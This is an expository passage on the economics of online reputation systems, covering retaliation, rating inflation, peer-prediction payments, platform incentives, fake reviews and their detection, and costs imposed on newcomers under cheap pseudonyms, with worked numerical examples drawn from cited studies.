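When both sides rate each other, each may respond to praise or complaints in kind. A dissatisfied buyer who rates first risks a complaint in return, and so may wait until the last moment or never write at all. *Engineering Trust* (Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels, 2012) used laboratory markets modeled on eBay to show that changing when and to whom feedback becomes visible can make it more accurate, which increases trust and makes trade more efficient. One way is to hide both ratings until both sides have submitted them. In 2008, eBay instead stopped sellers from giving buyers negative ratings.

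Many markets let traders withdraw a negative rating once the other side has put things right. In experiments, Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2015, *Conflict Resolution vs. Conflict Escalation in Online Markets*) found that this option led to more distorted ratings, less trust and less trustworthy behavior. A seller who has cheated can give the buyer a negative rating, then offer to withdraw it if the buyer does the same. Some buyers refused to bargain with their ratings even when this cost them money, which limited the damage.

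Airbnb tested hidden reviews on real trips in May and June 2014. For randomly chosen listings, neither the guest nor the host could read the other's review until both had submitted one or the review period had ended. For the other listings, each review appeared as soon as the guest or host submitted it. The table combines figures from Holtz and Fradkin with figures from *Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-sided Reputation Systems* (Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz, 2021).

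| Effect of hiding reviews | Guests | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews written | +2% | +10% |
| Reviews with negative text | +12% | +17% |
| Chance of reviewing within a day of the other side | +39% | +74% |

People wrote sooner partly because they wanted to read what the other side had written. Guests also gave 31% fewer one-star ratings, which Holtz and Fradkin attribute to guests retaliating less against hosts who had criticized them.

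These percentages are large partly because criticism was rare. The share of guest reviews containing negative text rose only from 13% to 14%, and the share of guest ratings with five stars fell from 74% to 73%. Fear of retaliation therefore explains little of Airbnb's high scores. Fradkin and colleagues also found that the new rule had no detectable effect on adverse selection, the problem of hidden quality.

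Politeness may matter more than fear of retaliation. A guest who has had breakfast with a host may not want to hurt them, even if the host can do nothing in return. *Review Text as a Leading Indicator of Displayed Reputation* (Safari, 2026) cites a finding by Abrardi and colleagues that personal contact between hosts and guests biases ratings upward. Hiding reviews until both sides have written theirs doesn't reduce this bias, because the host will eventually read the guest's review.

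### Why consequential ratings drift upward

Kindness can also raise ratings year after year. On oDesk, a freelance marketplace that later became Upwork, average ratings rose by one star over seven years. By 2014, 80.7% of ratings were between 4.75 and 5 stars. In *Reputation Inflation*, Apostolos Filippas, John Horton and Joseph Golden attribute the increase to clients feeling bad about giving low ratings, which make it harder for freelancers to get future work. What counts as low depends on the ratings other people give, so each generous rating raises the standard for the next client.

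If a third of jobs deserve 3 stars, a third 4 and a third 5, and clients at first report this honestly, the average is 4. If clients then refuse to rate any job below the previous average, the worst jobs also get 4 stars and the average rises to 4.33. It rises to 4.56 in the next round, then to 4.70, and keeps approaching 5 although nobody's work has changed.

Better work could also have raised the ratings on oDesk. To separate improvement from inflation, Filippas and colleagues compared clients' star ratings with their written comments. If freelancers had simply improved, the comments should have become more positive at the same pace, but the star ratings rose faster. This comparison may understate inflation, since clients can also become more generous in their comments.

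Clients also gave the platform private feedback that freelancers could not see. This feedback did not show the same upward drift while it remained private, but it started to rise when the platform began showing summaries of it to future clients. The clients and the kind of work were much the same, so the likely cause is that the feedback could now hurt the freelancer.

A rating motivates effort through D, the value a person loses after a bad report, but the same loss makes a sympathetic rater reluctant to give one. This is a serious difficulty for the theory of ratings as discipline. In the basic incentive condition, the incentive to work is D multiplied by how much shirking raises the probability of a bad report. If doubling D makes clients half as likely to complain, whatever the quality of the work, the incentive does not change.

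### Crowded scores and the information left in them

Ratings still tend to cluster near the top of the scale. Safari compared 2025 and 2026 snapshots of Airbnb in 34 US markets, matching 216,248 listings, and a typical listing showed between 4.5 and 5 stars. The review text contained information that the stars did not yet reflect. Among listings with the same rating, those with warmer past reviews tended to gain stars over the next year, while listings that received no new reviews showed no such gain. The effect is tiny, about a hundredth of a star for a typical difference in warmth, and Safari measures warmth with a word list that nobody has checked against human judgment.

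Ratings that are all one star too high, or crowded together on the scale, can still be useful to someone who knows how to read them. In *Ask More, Hear Less*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) separate this kind of shift in the scale from a real loss of information. They study Steam, a large store for PC games, which began asking players for reviews in October 2019. Reviews across the store rose from about 17,000 to about 70,000 a day.

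Steam doesn't publish when it prompts players for reviews, but a jump in the number of reviews suggests that the first prompt comes after three hours of play. Chen and colleagues compared reviews written just before and just after that point, using 21.6 million reviews of 315 games. Once the prompts began, there were 4.25 times as many reviews just after three hours as just before. The new reviews were also more positive. The jump in the share of positive reviews at three hours grew by 6.6 percentage points after Steam introduced the prompts.

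Steam scores a game by its percentage of positive reviews and gives it a label, such as "Very Positive", that changes at 95%, 80%, 70%, 40% and 20%. Suppose a bad update doubles the number of negative reviews per positive one. A game at 85% falls to 74% and drops to a lower label. A game at 93% falls only to 87% and keeps its label, even though its players' opinion has worsened just as much.

The data show this numbing effect. Chen and colleagues applied labels with Steam's percentage boundaries to the reviews on each side of the three-hour point. They then checked how often the label dropped when reviews from the first two hours of play, before any prompt, turned sharply worse:

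| Reviews used for the label | Before prompts | After prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Just under three hours | 41% | 47% |
| Just over three hours | 42% | 12% |

Much less information was lost than the labels suggest. The added reviews changed only about half as much as voluntary ones when early players' opinion changed, but there were many more of them. When Chen and colleagues compared equal numbers of reviews, the correlation with early players' opinion fell by 0.09 more above three hours than below. With all the reviews, the difference shrank to 0.03, which could easily be chance, though the margin of error also allows a loss of up to 0.13.

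Early players' opinion is an imperfect measure, because it barely reacted to failures that the developers later acknowledged. Players did complain about those failures, and the overall score fell by 2.9 percentage points when they occurred, compared with 1.0 before the prompts. Problems that make people complain can therefore still show up in a crowded score. Steam could catch more declines by moving its label boundaries, but none of the alternatives Chen and colleagues tried on the public score caught more without also raising more false alarms.

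### Changing the scale

A client can give five stars out of kindness without saying anything false, because nobody has defined what five stars mean. Nikhil Garg and Ramesh Johari tested scales with verbal descriptions in a randomized trial on an online labor market. The top grades had descriptions such as "the best I have ever hired", which a client could not say of an ordinary freelancer without lying. Stoikov and colleagues report that these scales significantly reduced rating inflation.

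Suppose half of the freelancers are excellent and the rest are adequate. If 95% of the excellent ones and 85% of the adequate ones get five stars, a client who sees five stars should raise the chance that the freelancer is excellent from 50% to only 53%. If stricter wording lowers those shares to 60% and 15%, the top grade raises the chance to 80%. But clients are still reluctant to cause harm under the stricter wording, and a short trial cannot show whether they would eventually call everyone the best.

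A platform can also give more weight to people who use the whole scale. Stoikov and colleagues divided Yelp's restaurant reviewers by the average rating they gave. The harshest quarter averaged below 3.38 stars and spread their ratings almost evenly from one to five. The most generous quarter averaged above 4.33 and gave mostly fives. When the researchers ranked restaurants using 20 ratings from one group or the other, the harsh reviewers' ratings better identified those with an overall score of 4.5. Because that score is an average of reviewers' opinions, the test shows which group better predicts what reviewers think overall, and that group may not be the better judge of the food.

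Fine scales also make it easier for prejudice to affect ratings unnoticed. In a 2025 *Nature* article, Tristan Botelho, Sora Jun and colleagues studied a home-services platform that replaced five stars with thumbs up or thumbs down. Under the old scale, customers gave non-white workers lower ratings, and those workers earned 91 cents for every dollar white workers earned for the same work. The racial gap disappeared after the switch. Later experiments suggested that the change had the largest effect on raters with subtly racist beliefs.

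The crowding of ratings near the top of the scale helps explain how a small bias could matter so much. If one customer in five takes a single star off an otherwise perfect rating because of a worker's race, the worker's average falls from 5 to 4.8, which can lose them jobs on a platform where most people are close to 5. On a thumbs-up or thumbs-down scale, the same customers would probably still choose "up", because the work was good. However, that scale can't distinguish a good plumber from an outstanding one. This matters when customers rate fairly, but much less when the difference between four and five stars mostly reflects the worker's race.

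### Paying for reports that nobody can check

A rating scale can't make an unwilling rater report truthfully, and the platform usually can't verify whether a room felt clean. Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed a solution called peer prediction in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2005). It pays a rater according to how well their report predicts another rater's report about the same seller.

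Suppose half of sellers deliver a good item 90% of the time and the other half do so 50% of the time. A buyer who receives a good item should think there is a 76% chance that the next buyer from the same seller will get one too. After a bad item, that chance is 57%. A buyer's own experience should therefore change what they expect the next buyer to report.

Paying $1 whenever two reports match would not work. Even a buyer with a bad item expects the next report to be good more often than not, and so would do better by reporting "good". The platform has to pay more for the rarer kind of match. Say it pays $1 if both buyers report "good", $2 if both report "bad", and nothing if they disagree. If the other buyer is honest, the expected payments are:

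| Item received | Reporting "good" | Reporting "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| Good | $0.76 | $0.49 |
| Bad | $0.57 | $0.87 |

An honest report earns more in both cases. Miller and colleagues derive payments of this kind from scoring rules, formulas that pay forecasters most, on average, for stating the probabilities they believe. Larger payments can also outweigh other motives, but they cost the platform more. Here an honest complaint earns $0.30 more than false praise. If a guest would give up $3 to avoid hurting a friendly host, every payment would have to be ten times as large, and the average report would cost the platform nearly $8.

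Honest reporting is only one of the equilibria. If all buyers always give the same report, their reports always match, and each buyer earns $1 if that report is "good" or $2 if it is "bad". Honest buyers earn $0.79 on average because their experiences sometimes differ. Always reporting "good" and always reporting "bad" are both equilibria because no buyer gains by deviating alone, but the reports then contain no information about sellers.

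In 2013, Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh found a way to remove this attraction. In a simple version of their scheme, raters earn a reward when their reports about the same seller agree and lose the same amount when their reports about different sellers agree. In the example, honest reports match 66% of the time for the same seller and 58% of the time for different sellers, so honest raters gain more than they lose on average. Raters who always say "good" agree just as often about different sellers as about the same one, so they earn nothing overall.

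In a 2014 experiment called *Trick or Treat*, Xi Alice Gao, Andrew Mao and colleagues had people play a peer-prediction game repeatedly. Many players learned to coordinate on uninformative equilibria, in which their reports revealed nothing, even in versions where honesty would have paid more. When the payment did not depend on other people's reports, most players told the truth. Peer-prediction payments may therefore do harm on a platform where most raters have no strong reason to lie.

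Peer prediction also depends on sellers differing in some lasting way that buyers can't see. When everyone knows a seller's ability and how hard the seller will work, one buyer's bad item is bad luck and doesn't change the next buyer's chances, so the platform can't use the next buyer's report to check this one. Witkowski showed that no payment scheme can guarantee honest reports in the basic model of such sellers, but that one can if buyers believe there is even a small chance that the seller is a commitment type who always cooperates.

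### The platform's own interest

Some platforms encourage lenient ratings, though they could ask for stricter ones. Uber tells riders that "5 stars means the ride went without issues", and Airbnb has described five stars as meaning everything was as expected. Under these descriptions, adequate and superb service both get five stars.

Benkert and Schmutzler (2026), in *A Theory of Likes*, show why a platform that earns money from sales might choose such a standard even if every rater is honest. In their model, a product may be good, bad or a matter of taste. A buyer gives it a "like" if their satisfaction reaches the standard the platform sets. The next buyer chooses between this product and an unrated alternative.

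Suppose 40% of products are good and worth 1, 10% are bad and worth nothing, and the other half are worth 0.5 on average, with tastes evenly divided. An unrated product is then worth 0.65. The platform can set the standard so low that everything except a bad product gets a like, or so high that only a good one does:

| Standard | Products that get a like | Value of a liked product | Average gain to buyers from the rating |
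|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 90% | 0.72 | 0.065 |
| Strict | 40% | 1 | 0.14 |

Buyers gain more than twice as much under the strict standard as under the lenient one, but the rated product sells less than half as often. If bad products were common instead, buyers would also prefer the lenient standard, because they would mainly want to avoid a bad one. Benkert and Schmutzler find that a platform that maximizes sales usually prefers the lenient standard in either case. The model includes only sales of the rated product, so the conflict between buyers and the platform is weaker in a marketplace that earns the same commission on the alternative.

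If most buyers share a preference, a standard between the two extremes can be best for buyers, because they can then also learn from a like which kind of product the majority enjoys. Buyers with unusual tastes may do best by choosing what other people dislike.

Decker (2022), in *What's in an Airbnb Five-Star Rating?*, uses Airbnb data to estimate a model of a similar choice. More than 71% of US listings displayed five stars in 2019. In the model, giving the same top rating to every listing above an adequate level makes customers willing to consider more listings, which increases Airbnb's market share and profits.

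In the model of Chiba-Okabe and Plotkin, the platform may also mislabel dishonest sellers. An honest sale gives the buyer and the seller 0.85 each. In a dishonest sale, the seller gains 1 and the buyer loses 1. The platform collects a commission of 0.72 on every sale, honest or not. Sellers gradually copy whichever conduct earns more.

Suppose the platform labels 60% of honest sellers and 10% of dishonest sellers "good". Then 73.1% of visits end in a sale and 27% of sellers are dishonest. If the platform instead gives the label to 25% of dishonest sellers, sales rise to 74.5% of visits and the share of dishonest sellers rises to 31%. The platform earns about 2% more, but the average buyer's gain falls by a fifth, from 0.34 to 0.27. The platform's own interest limits how far it will go, because once more than about 28% of dishonest sellers carry the label, honesty is no longer profitable and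 trade collapses.

Labeling sellers accurately costs money in practice, and Chiba-Okabe and Plotkin find cases in which the platform would pay to make bad sellers harder to recognize. A platform that can set its own commission has more reason to label sellers accurately. A high fee takes a larger share of an honest seller's profit than of a cheat's, so the platform needs accurate labels to keep honest sellers in the market.

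Neither of these models includes buyers who leave the platform for good after a bad experience. Nosko and Tadelis argue that a disappointed buyer often blames eBay as well as the seller, which harms honest sellers too. In their search experiment, buyers who saw better sellers first were more likely to return, so eBay had a commercial reason to use accurate information about quality. It could use that information to rank search results without showing buyers the less flattering score.

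## What happens when a higher rating can be bought

A seller can also raise a rating without serving customers better, by writing favorable reviews or paying others to do so. The writers try to make these reviews look real, so economists have mostly inferred their presence from patterns in the data.

### Who cheats, and how long the gain lasts

In *Promotional Reviews*, Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier (2014) compared the reviews that 2,931 US hotels had received on TripAdvisor and Expedia by October 2011. Anyone could review a hotel on TripAdvisor, but Expedia accepted reviews only from people who had recently booked a night at the hotel through its site, which made faking a review much more expensive. If one type of hotel gets unusually good reviews on TripAdvisor compared with Expedia, fake praise is a likely cause.

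Mayzlin and colleagues expected the owner of a single hotel to cheat more than a company with many, because a fake review helps only one hotel but the punishment can reach all of a company's hotels. When an executive at an Irish hotel solicited positive reviews, for example, TripAdvisor also removed reviews from other hotels in the same group. The results fit this reasoning. On TripAdvisor, where the average hotel had 120 reviews, they estimate that an independent hotel with a small owner had about seven more fake positive reviews than a chain hotel with a large owner. They also estimate that a hotel within half a kilometer of such an independent had about six more fake negative reviews than an isolated hotel.

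The evidence of sabotage is stronger than the evidence of self-praise. TripAdvisor's users might like independent hotels more than Expedia's users do, but they have no obvious reason to dislike hotels next to one. The study compares types of hotels and the two sites but doesn't follow hotels over time, so it doesn't show how long a hotel benefits.

*Fake It Till You Make It* (Luca and Zervas, 2016) used Yelp's own filter, which marked about 16% of restaurant reviews as suspicious, to identify fake reviews. Restaurants were more likely to fake favorable reviews when they had few reviews or had recently received bad ones. A fake review has more effect when there are few others, since one five-star review raises a 3-star average to 3.33 if a restaurant has five reviews but only to 3.004 if it has 500. Chains, which benefit less from Yelp, cheated less, and restaurants facing more competition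 received more unfavorable fake reviews. These findings depend on the filter being roughly right, although data on businesses that Yelp caught in a sting supported them. They don't show how long fake reviews help a restaurant.

He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2021), in *The Market for Fake Reviews*, directly observed sellers buying reviews. Their research assistants joined private Facebook groups where Amazon sellers recruited reviewers, and identified about 1,500 products over nine months. A recruit bought the product on Amazon, posted a five-star review and received a full refund through PayPal. For about 15% of the products, the seller also paid a commission, averaging $6.24. Because the recruit had bought the product, Amazon labeled the review a "verified purchase".

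The seller's main cost in buying a fake review is the product itself. On a $25 item that costs $15 to make, a fake review costs about $19 including taxes and fees, and each genuine sale earns $8, so the seller needs 2.4 extra sales per review to break even. If the item costs $20 to make, the seller needs 8.1. At a given price, buying reviews is most profitable for sellers of goods that cost little to make.

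Before recruiting began, the products' average rating was slightly higher than that of comparable products, and many already had a large number of reviews. Once it began, their weekly average rating rose from about 4.3 to 4.5 stars, then fell back within two to four weeks. The number of new reviews per week roughly doubled and stayed high for more than a month. Sales also rose but fell once the campaign ended, while the products kept their better positions in search results for at least two more months.

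Sellers often cut prices and bought advertising at the same time, so He and colleagues needed a way to isolate the effect of the reviews. They used Amazon's sudden deletion of reviews in March 2020, which was much larger than usual. The 74 products whose sellers had started recruiting reviewers around then gained little from the recruiting. Their sales ranks ended up about 45% worse than those of products whose campaigns the deletions did not affect. The two groups differed somewhat in age and earlier ratings, so He and colleagues matched similar products to account for this.

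When the campaigns ended, the share of one-star reviews rose sharply, especially for products that had been on Amazon for less than 60 days. He et al. conclude that sellers buy reviews mostly for low-quality products. Some customers may have given one star to bring down a rating they thought too high, but the comments in one-star reviews focused on problems like broken products and wasted money.

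### A limit on what punishment can do

Fake reviews also weaken the incentive to work. In the basic incentive condition, a seller works if c ≤ δ(β − α)D, where D is the value lost through a bad report. Now let the seller pay f to cancel the effect of a bad report, by buying enough praise to restore the old rating. The loss from a bad report can then never exceed f, so the condition becomes

**c ≤ (β − α) × (the smaller of δD and f).**

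With c = 1, α = 0.1 and β = 0.5, the seller works only if f, the price of a good review, is at least 2.5. If f is lower, the seller does better by shirking and buying reviews when buyers complain. Raising the loss D doesn't help, because the seller can always buy reviews instead of bearing it.

### Why buyers cannot simply subtract the cheating

Buyers cannot tell how much of a particular seller's high score was bought, because some sellers find cheating cheaper or less troubling than others do. If every seller bought the same boost, buyers could subtract it, as employers subtract a manager's expected effort in Holmstrom's model.

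*Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) studies people who differ in what they would do if nobody were judging them and in how easily they can game the measure. As the stakes rise, the measure reveals more about their ability to game it and less about their natural behavior.

In a simple model, a seller's score equals their honest rating plus a boost b. The boost costs b²/(2g), where g is the seller's gaming ability, and each point of score earns the seller a reward w, so the seller chooses b = gw. If honest ratings and gaming ability are unrelated and each has a variance of 1, honest ratings account for 1/(1 + w²) of the variance of scores. That share is 80% if w is 0.5, 50% if w is 1 and 20% if w is 2.

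Frankel and Kartik also find that showing the measure to more people can make it less useful to those who already had it. If lenders start using a seller's rating to set interest rates, for example, the seller has more reason to inflate it, so the shoppers who relied on it learn less from it.

Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, propose that decision makers commit in advance to react less to the data than the data seem to justify. In the example, suppose the platform estimates each seller's honest rating by subtracting the average boost from the score and multiplying the result by a weight. A seller gains 1 for each point of the estimate, so the reward w for each extra point of score equals the weight.

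- If the platform takes scores at face value, with a weight of 1, its estimates have an error variance of 1. It would do just as well by ignoring the scores.
- If it keeps adjusting the weight to fit the latest data, it ends up at about 0.68. The error variance is then 0.318.
- If it commits to a weight of 0.59, sellers cheat less and the error variance falls to 0.289.

When the platform uses a weight of 0.59, the data are clean enough to justify a weight of 0.74. Switching would reduce the error to 0.258 until sellers noticed and began to cheat more. The platform therefore gains from commitment only if it resists an obvious improvement, which may be hard if its software constantly updates to fit new data.

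A platform with several measures can also change how much weight each one gets. In *Scoring Strategic Agents*, Ian Ball finds that the most accurate score gives some measures less weight than pure prediction would, to discourage people from distorting them, and gives others more weight so that the score remains correct on average. For instance, a platform might give less weight to a seller's stars and more to the record of when parcels were posted.

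Eduardo Perez-Richet and Vasiliki Skreta study pass/fail tests whose inputs people can falsify. The best tests they find set a stricter standard than the tester needs. Some people who fall short of the real standard also pass by chance, which leaves them with less to gain from cheating.

### When 4.9 stars are better than 5

*Suspicious Perfection* (Nguyen, 2026) considers a platform that gives sellers an extra reward for a high score, such as a badge or a better place in search results. Each seller's quality is either high or low and never changes. Each seller has an honest rating and can pay to display a higher one, at a cost that varies from seller to seller. Buyers understand this and judge each score by which sellers display it.

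A small example shows what a large reward for the top label can do. The platform has 400 sellers, and honest ratings would give 100 of them the top label, 100 the second and 200 the bottom one. The numbers of good sellers in these groups are 80, 60 and 40. If 90% of the sellers in the lower two groups buy the top label, the labels change as follows:

| Label | Sellers, honest ratings | Good | Sellers, after cheating | Good |
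|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 100 | 80% | 370 | 46% |
| Second | 100 | 60% | 10 | 60% |
| Bottom | 200 | 20% | 20 | 20% |

A seller with the second label is now more likely to be good than one with the top label, but only 10 of the 400 sellers have the second label. The top label is hardly more informative than no label, since 45% of all sellers are good.

Suppose a buyer gains 1 from a good seller and loses 1 to a bad one. With honest ratings, the buyer deals with sellers in the top two groups and gains an average of 0.20 per seller encountered. After the cheating, the buyer avoids sellers with the top label, and the average gain falls to 0.005. Buyers still interpret every label correctly, but they can no longer find most of the good sellers.

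Nguyen proves that once the reward is so large that sellers either keep their honest rating or cheat to get the top one, raising the reward further makes the ratings less informative in Blackwell's sense. If 50% of the sellers in the lower two groups cheated instead of 90%, 50 would keep the second label and 100 the bottom one. Randomly replacing four in five of those labels with the top label would reproduce the 90% case. This added noise cannot help anyone who uses the ratings, whatever decision they face. When a reward level has more than one equilibrium, the theorem applies only to comparisons between corresponding equilibria.

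Even when fake reviews are cheap, a 5.0 rating can be a worse sign of quality than a 4.9 only if the higher score brings an extra reward. If buyers trusted 5.0 no more than 4.9 and the platform rewarded both equally, no seller would pay to move from 4.9 to 5.0. Only sellers who had earned a 5.0 honestly would display it, so buyers would have good reason to trust it more. Even with an extra reward, the 5.0 may not be the worse sign.

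In Nguyen's numerical example, half of all sellers are good and ratings run from 4.4 to 5.0. To display 5.0 after rounding, a seller with an honest rating of 4.4 needs eleven fake reviews for every honest one, while a seller with an honest rating of 4.9 needs one for every honest one. A reward of 1 equals what a seller would gain if buyers went from being sure it was bad to being sure it was good. The last column compares buyers' average gain from the ratings with their gain from honest ratings.

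| Extra reward for 5.0 | Sellers showing 5.0 | Good at 5.0 | Good at 4.9 | Value to buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest ratings, no cheating | 12% | 83% | 81% | 100% |
| 0 | 16% | 79% | 68% | 63% |
| 2 | 50% | 65% | 80% | 53% |
| 16 | 93% | 53% | 81% | 11% |
| 100 | 99.998% | 50% | 81% | Almost 0% |

Cheating destroys more than a third of the ratings' value even without an extra reward, because sellers still gain from buyers' good opinion. The reversal between 4.9 and 5.0 first appears at a reward of about 0.65. A reward of 2 for reaching 4.8, such as a badge, does more damage than the same reward for reaching 5.0, because 4.8 takes far fewer fake reviews to reach. The reward at 4.8 lowers the ratings' value to 43%.

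Nguyen cites a 2017 study by Maslowska, Malthouse and Bernritter in which real shoppers were sometimes most likely to buy a product when its rating was less than perfect. Other factors, such as prices or the number of reviews, could explain this, so it doesn't show that shoppers suspect cheating.

Nguyen suggests that platforms avoid reversals by dividing a fixed amount of exposure according to how likely sellers with each score are to be good, instead of rewarding the score itself. Buyers' trust then always rises with the score. But the platform would need an independent measure of quality, such as audits, and Nguyen does not show that the ratings would become more informative overall. The model also leaves out effort. A large reward might persuade some sellers to improve their service, and a platform would have to weigh the improvement against the lost information.

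### When cheating reveals quality

Nguyen assumes that good and bad sellers with the same honest rating face the same costs and rewards, so they cheat equally often. Bad sellers can still cheat more often overall because more of them have low honest ratings. In the example with three labels, 82% of bad sellers and 50% of good sellers cheat. But buyers who already know a seller's honest rating would learn nothing more about quality from finding out whether the seller cheated.

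Without this assumption, the decision to cheat is itself evidence. The next table changes who buys the top label in the same example, taking the cheating as given without asking whether it would be an equilibrium:

| Who buys the top label | Good at top | Good at second | Good at bottom | Buyer's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 80% | 60% | 20% | 0.20 |
| 90% of all lower-rated sellers | 46% | 60% | 20% | 0.005 |
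| 90% of bad lower-rated sellers | 29% | 94% | 71% | 0.20 |
| 90% of good lower-rated sellers | 89% | 13% | 2% | 0.375 |

If only bad sellers buy higher ratings, a buyer who knows this avoids the top label and does as well as with honest ratings. An unaware buyer who trusts the top label loses heavily. If only good sellers buy higher ratings, the ratings become more useful than honest ones, because good sellers with unlucky records can correct their ratings.

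Dellarocas argued for this last possibility in 2006. According to He and colleagues, Dellarocas found that high-quality sellers buy more fake reviews if demand rises faster and faster as ratings improve. Suppose that 0.2 extra stars bring 2 more sales to a mediocre seller and 10 more to a good one, and that each sale earns 1. If the extra stars cost 5, only the good seller buys them.

When the better of two sellers buys more stars, the gap between their ratings widens. If their honest ratings would average 4.0 and 4.2, with random errors that have a standard deviation of 0.2, the better seller has the higher rating 76% of the time without the purchased stars and 92% of the time with them. In this case, fake reviews resemble advertising that only good firms find worthwhile.

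Demand could have this shape on a site where the highest-rated products get most of the visibility. But a model that Mayzlin published the same year has the opposite result, with producers of worse goods spending more on disguised promotion. The Amazon evidence supports Mayzlin. If good new products had been using fake reviews to get noticed, their ratings should have stayed high after the campaigns, but new products had some of the sharpest increases in one-star reviews. The margins also support Mayzlin's result, because a cheaply made product needs fewer extra sales to pay for each review.

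### Detection and the law

Requiring reviewers to buy the product makes fake reviews more expensive, but sellers use the Facebook groups to get around the rule. The rule works better against sabotage, because a seller who wants to post a fake complaint about a rival's product has to buy it at full price.

A review's text is an unreliable sign of whether it is fake. In Nautilus' *How Can We Spot Fake Product Reviews?*, Hollenbeck points out that fake reviewers have a strong financial reason to get past Amazon's filter. In *Detecting Fake Review Buyers Using Network Structure*, He, Hollenbeck and colleagues (2022) look at the connections between products instead. Someone who reviews for many paying sellers links products that otherwise have little in common, and a single seller cannot easily hide those links.

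Software that writes convincing reviews probably matters more on sites where anyone can post than on Amazon. On Amazon, most of the cost of a fake review is refunding the reviewer for the product, so getting the text for free saves the seller little. Where anyone can post, writing is a larger part of the cost, though the risk of getting caught remains.

Amazon eventually deleted about 43% of the reviews of the products that He and colleagues tracked, and it seemed to choose them well. But the deleted reviews had been up for more than 100 days on average, while the typical recruiting campaign lasted 23 days, so sellers had usually made their extra sales by the time the reviews were deleted. Amazon rarely banned these sellers or removed their products, and it didn't lower the products' search positions when it deleted the reviews. He and colleagues suggest that lowering search positions could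 turn buying fake reviews from profitable to very unprofitable.

Platforms can also leave fake reviews up and mark them as fake. In laboratory experiments by Ananthakrishnan, Li and Smith, this could increase people's trust in the platform. Marking a bought review also gives buyers evidence against the seller, whereas deleting it only restores the earlier rating.

In February 2019, the US Federal Trade Commission brought its first case over paid fake reviews on an independent retail site, against a company that had bought Amazon reviews for its weight-loss supplement. In August 2024, the agency adopted a rule that specifically bans buying or selling fake reviews, including those written by AI, and lets it seek fines from businesses that knowingly break the rule. The UK banned fake reviews in April 2025 and also required sites that publish reviews to take reasonable steps to prevent and remove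 fake ones.

The duty on websites may matter more than the ban on sellers. Sherry He and colleagues found US trademark records for the sellers of about 70% of the products they tracked, and 84% of those products came from sellers in China, where American and British regulators have little power to collect fines. Amazon can punish these sellers directly by hiding their products or closing their accounts, although this is less of a deterrent to sellers who can easily open new accounts.

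## What happens when a bad record can be erased or abandoned

A rating can only discipline someone who has to keep it. If a seller can open a new account for free, the most they can lose from a complaint is the gap between their present standing and a newcomer's. That gap is the upper limit on D in the basic incentive condition, so the effort that ratings can motivate depends on how badly newcomers fare in the market.

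### Why newcomers have to be distrusted

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, describe a woman who won sympathy in an online eating-disorder group with an invented story. When the members found her out, she moved to a group for survivors of sexual abuse, and after that group banished her, to another. A supposed 15-year-old deceived a group for parents of premature babies in a similar way. Its members then began checking whether people were parents of premature babies, and the suspicion put off some newcomers.

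In their model, people meet at random each period and play a prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators get 1 each and two defectors get 0. A defector who meets a cooperator gets 2, and the cooperator loses 1. A share e of the members leaves each period, and the same number of newcomers arrive. Everyone can see the full history of every name, but a member can take a new name for free and then look exactly like a newcomer.

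If names were permanent, the community could keep everyone cooperating by refusing to cooperate for one period with anyone who had just cheated. If names can be replaced for free, a cheater can avoid this punishment by returning as a newcomer. The community could threaten to stop cooperating altogether after any offense. But in a large community, somebody commits an offense by accident in almost every period, by hitting the wrong key or losing a connection, so cooperation would soon end. For the same reason, distrusting newcomers only after a period in which somebody cheated would mean distrusting them nearly all the time.

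Friedman and Resnick's solution is to make newcomers pay dues. When a newcomer meets an established member, the newcomer cooperates and the member defects with probability q. A member who cheats gains 1 today and, with probability 1 − e, is still around next period as a newcomer. Newcomers meet an established member with probability 1 − e and lose 2q on average when they do. Established members meet a newcomer with probability e and gain q. A period as a newcomer is therefore worth q(2 − e) less than a period as an established member, and cheating doesn't pay if

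**1 ≤ (1 − e)(2 − e)q.**

If a tenth of the members leave each period, q has to be about 0.58, and an honest newcomer can expect a first-period payoff of about −0.05 instead of 1. Each payment of dues lowers the newcomer's payoff by 2 but raises an established member's by only 1. The average loss is e/(2 − e) of what full cooperation would yield, where e is the share of members who leave each period. The loss rises with turnover, from 5% in this example to 14% if a quarter of the members leave.

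Friedman and Resnick prove that, in a large community where people sometimes make mistakes, no equilibrium does noticeably better than one in which newcomers make a transfer to established members. Any arrangement that deters cheating has to treat established members better than newcomers, and a transfer creates this gap with the least waste. Starting newcomers on small deals wastes more because their partners lose business too. People who trade cards for the game Magic use a kind of transfer when they expect a trader without a record to send cards first.

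### Entry fees and once-only names

An entry fee could replace the dues. If the community divided the fees among its members, no value would be lost. But some people would stay just to collect the payments, and those who expected to leave soon would not recover their fees.

If the community keeps the money, a single fee has to suit both rich and poor members. Suppose a tenth of the members leave each period and rich members care only a hundredth as much about money as poor ones do. A rich member who cheats gains 1 and has a 90% chance of having to pay the fee again, so the fee has to be at least 111 to deter them. A poor member expects to stay for ten periods and gain at most 10 in all, so they won't pay 111 to join.

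Friedman and Resnick prefer names that each person can obtain only once per community. An intermediary checks a person's real identity and certifies one pseudonym, using encryption so that it never learns which one. They compare the encrypted certification to signing a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside, which transfers the signature to a letter that the signer cannot read. People could still use uncertified names, but others would distrust anyone who did, so anyone who meant to behave well would use the certified name. The community could then trust newcomers, but it would have to rely on the intermediary not to certify anyone twice.

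### Where a new seller's rating should start

Dellarocas reached a similar conclusion about dues in the model of a seller whose ability everyone knows. The platform shows x, the number of negatives among N reports. In the best equilibrium, each negative lowers the value of the seller's future by just enough to make effort worthwhile, so a seller who starts with x negatives has a future worth

**V(x) = V(0) − xc/[δ(β − α)].**

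If newcomers start with a clean record, any seller can exchange a bad record for one worth V(0). Negatives then do sellers no harm, so every seller cheats and re-enters, and buyers, expecting this, pay less. Starting newcomers partway down the scale doesn't solve the problem. If they start with 10 negatives out of 30, a seller with 10 negatives has no reason to avoid an eleventh. The platform can remove the temptation only by giving newcomers the worst rating, x = N, because no seller can then gain by starting again.

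This costs a new seller Nc/[δ(β − α)], which is smallest when buyers see only the latest rating (N = 1). The table uses α = 0.1 and β = 1, as before.

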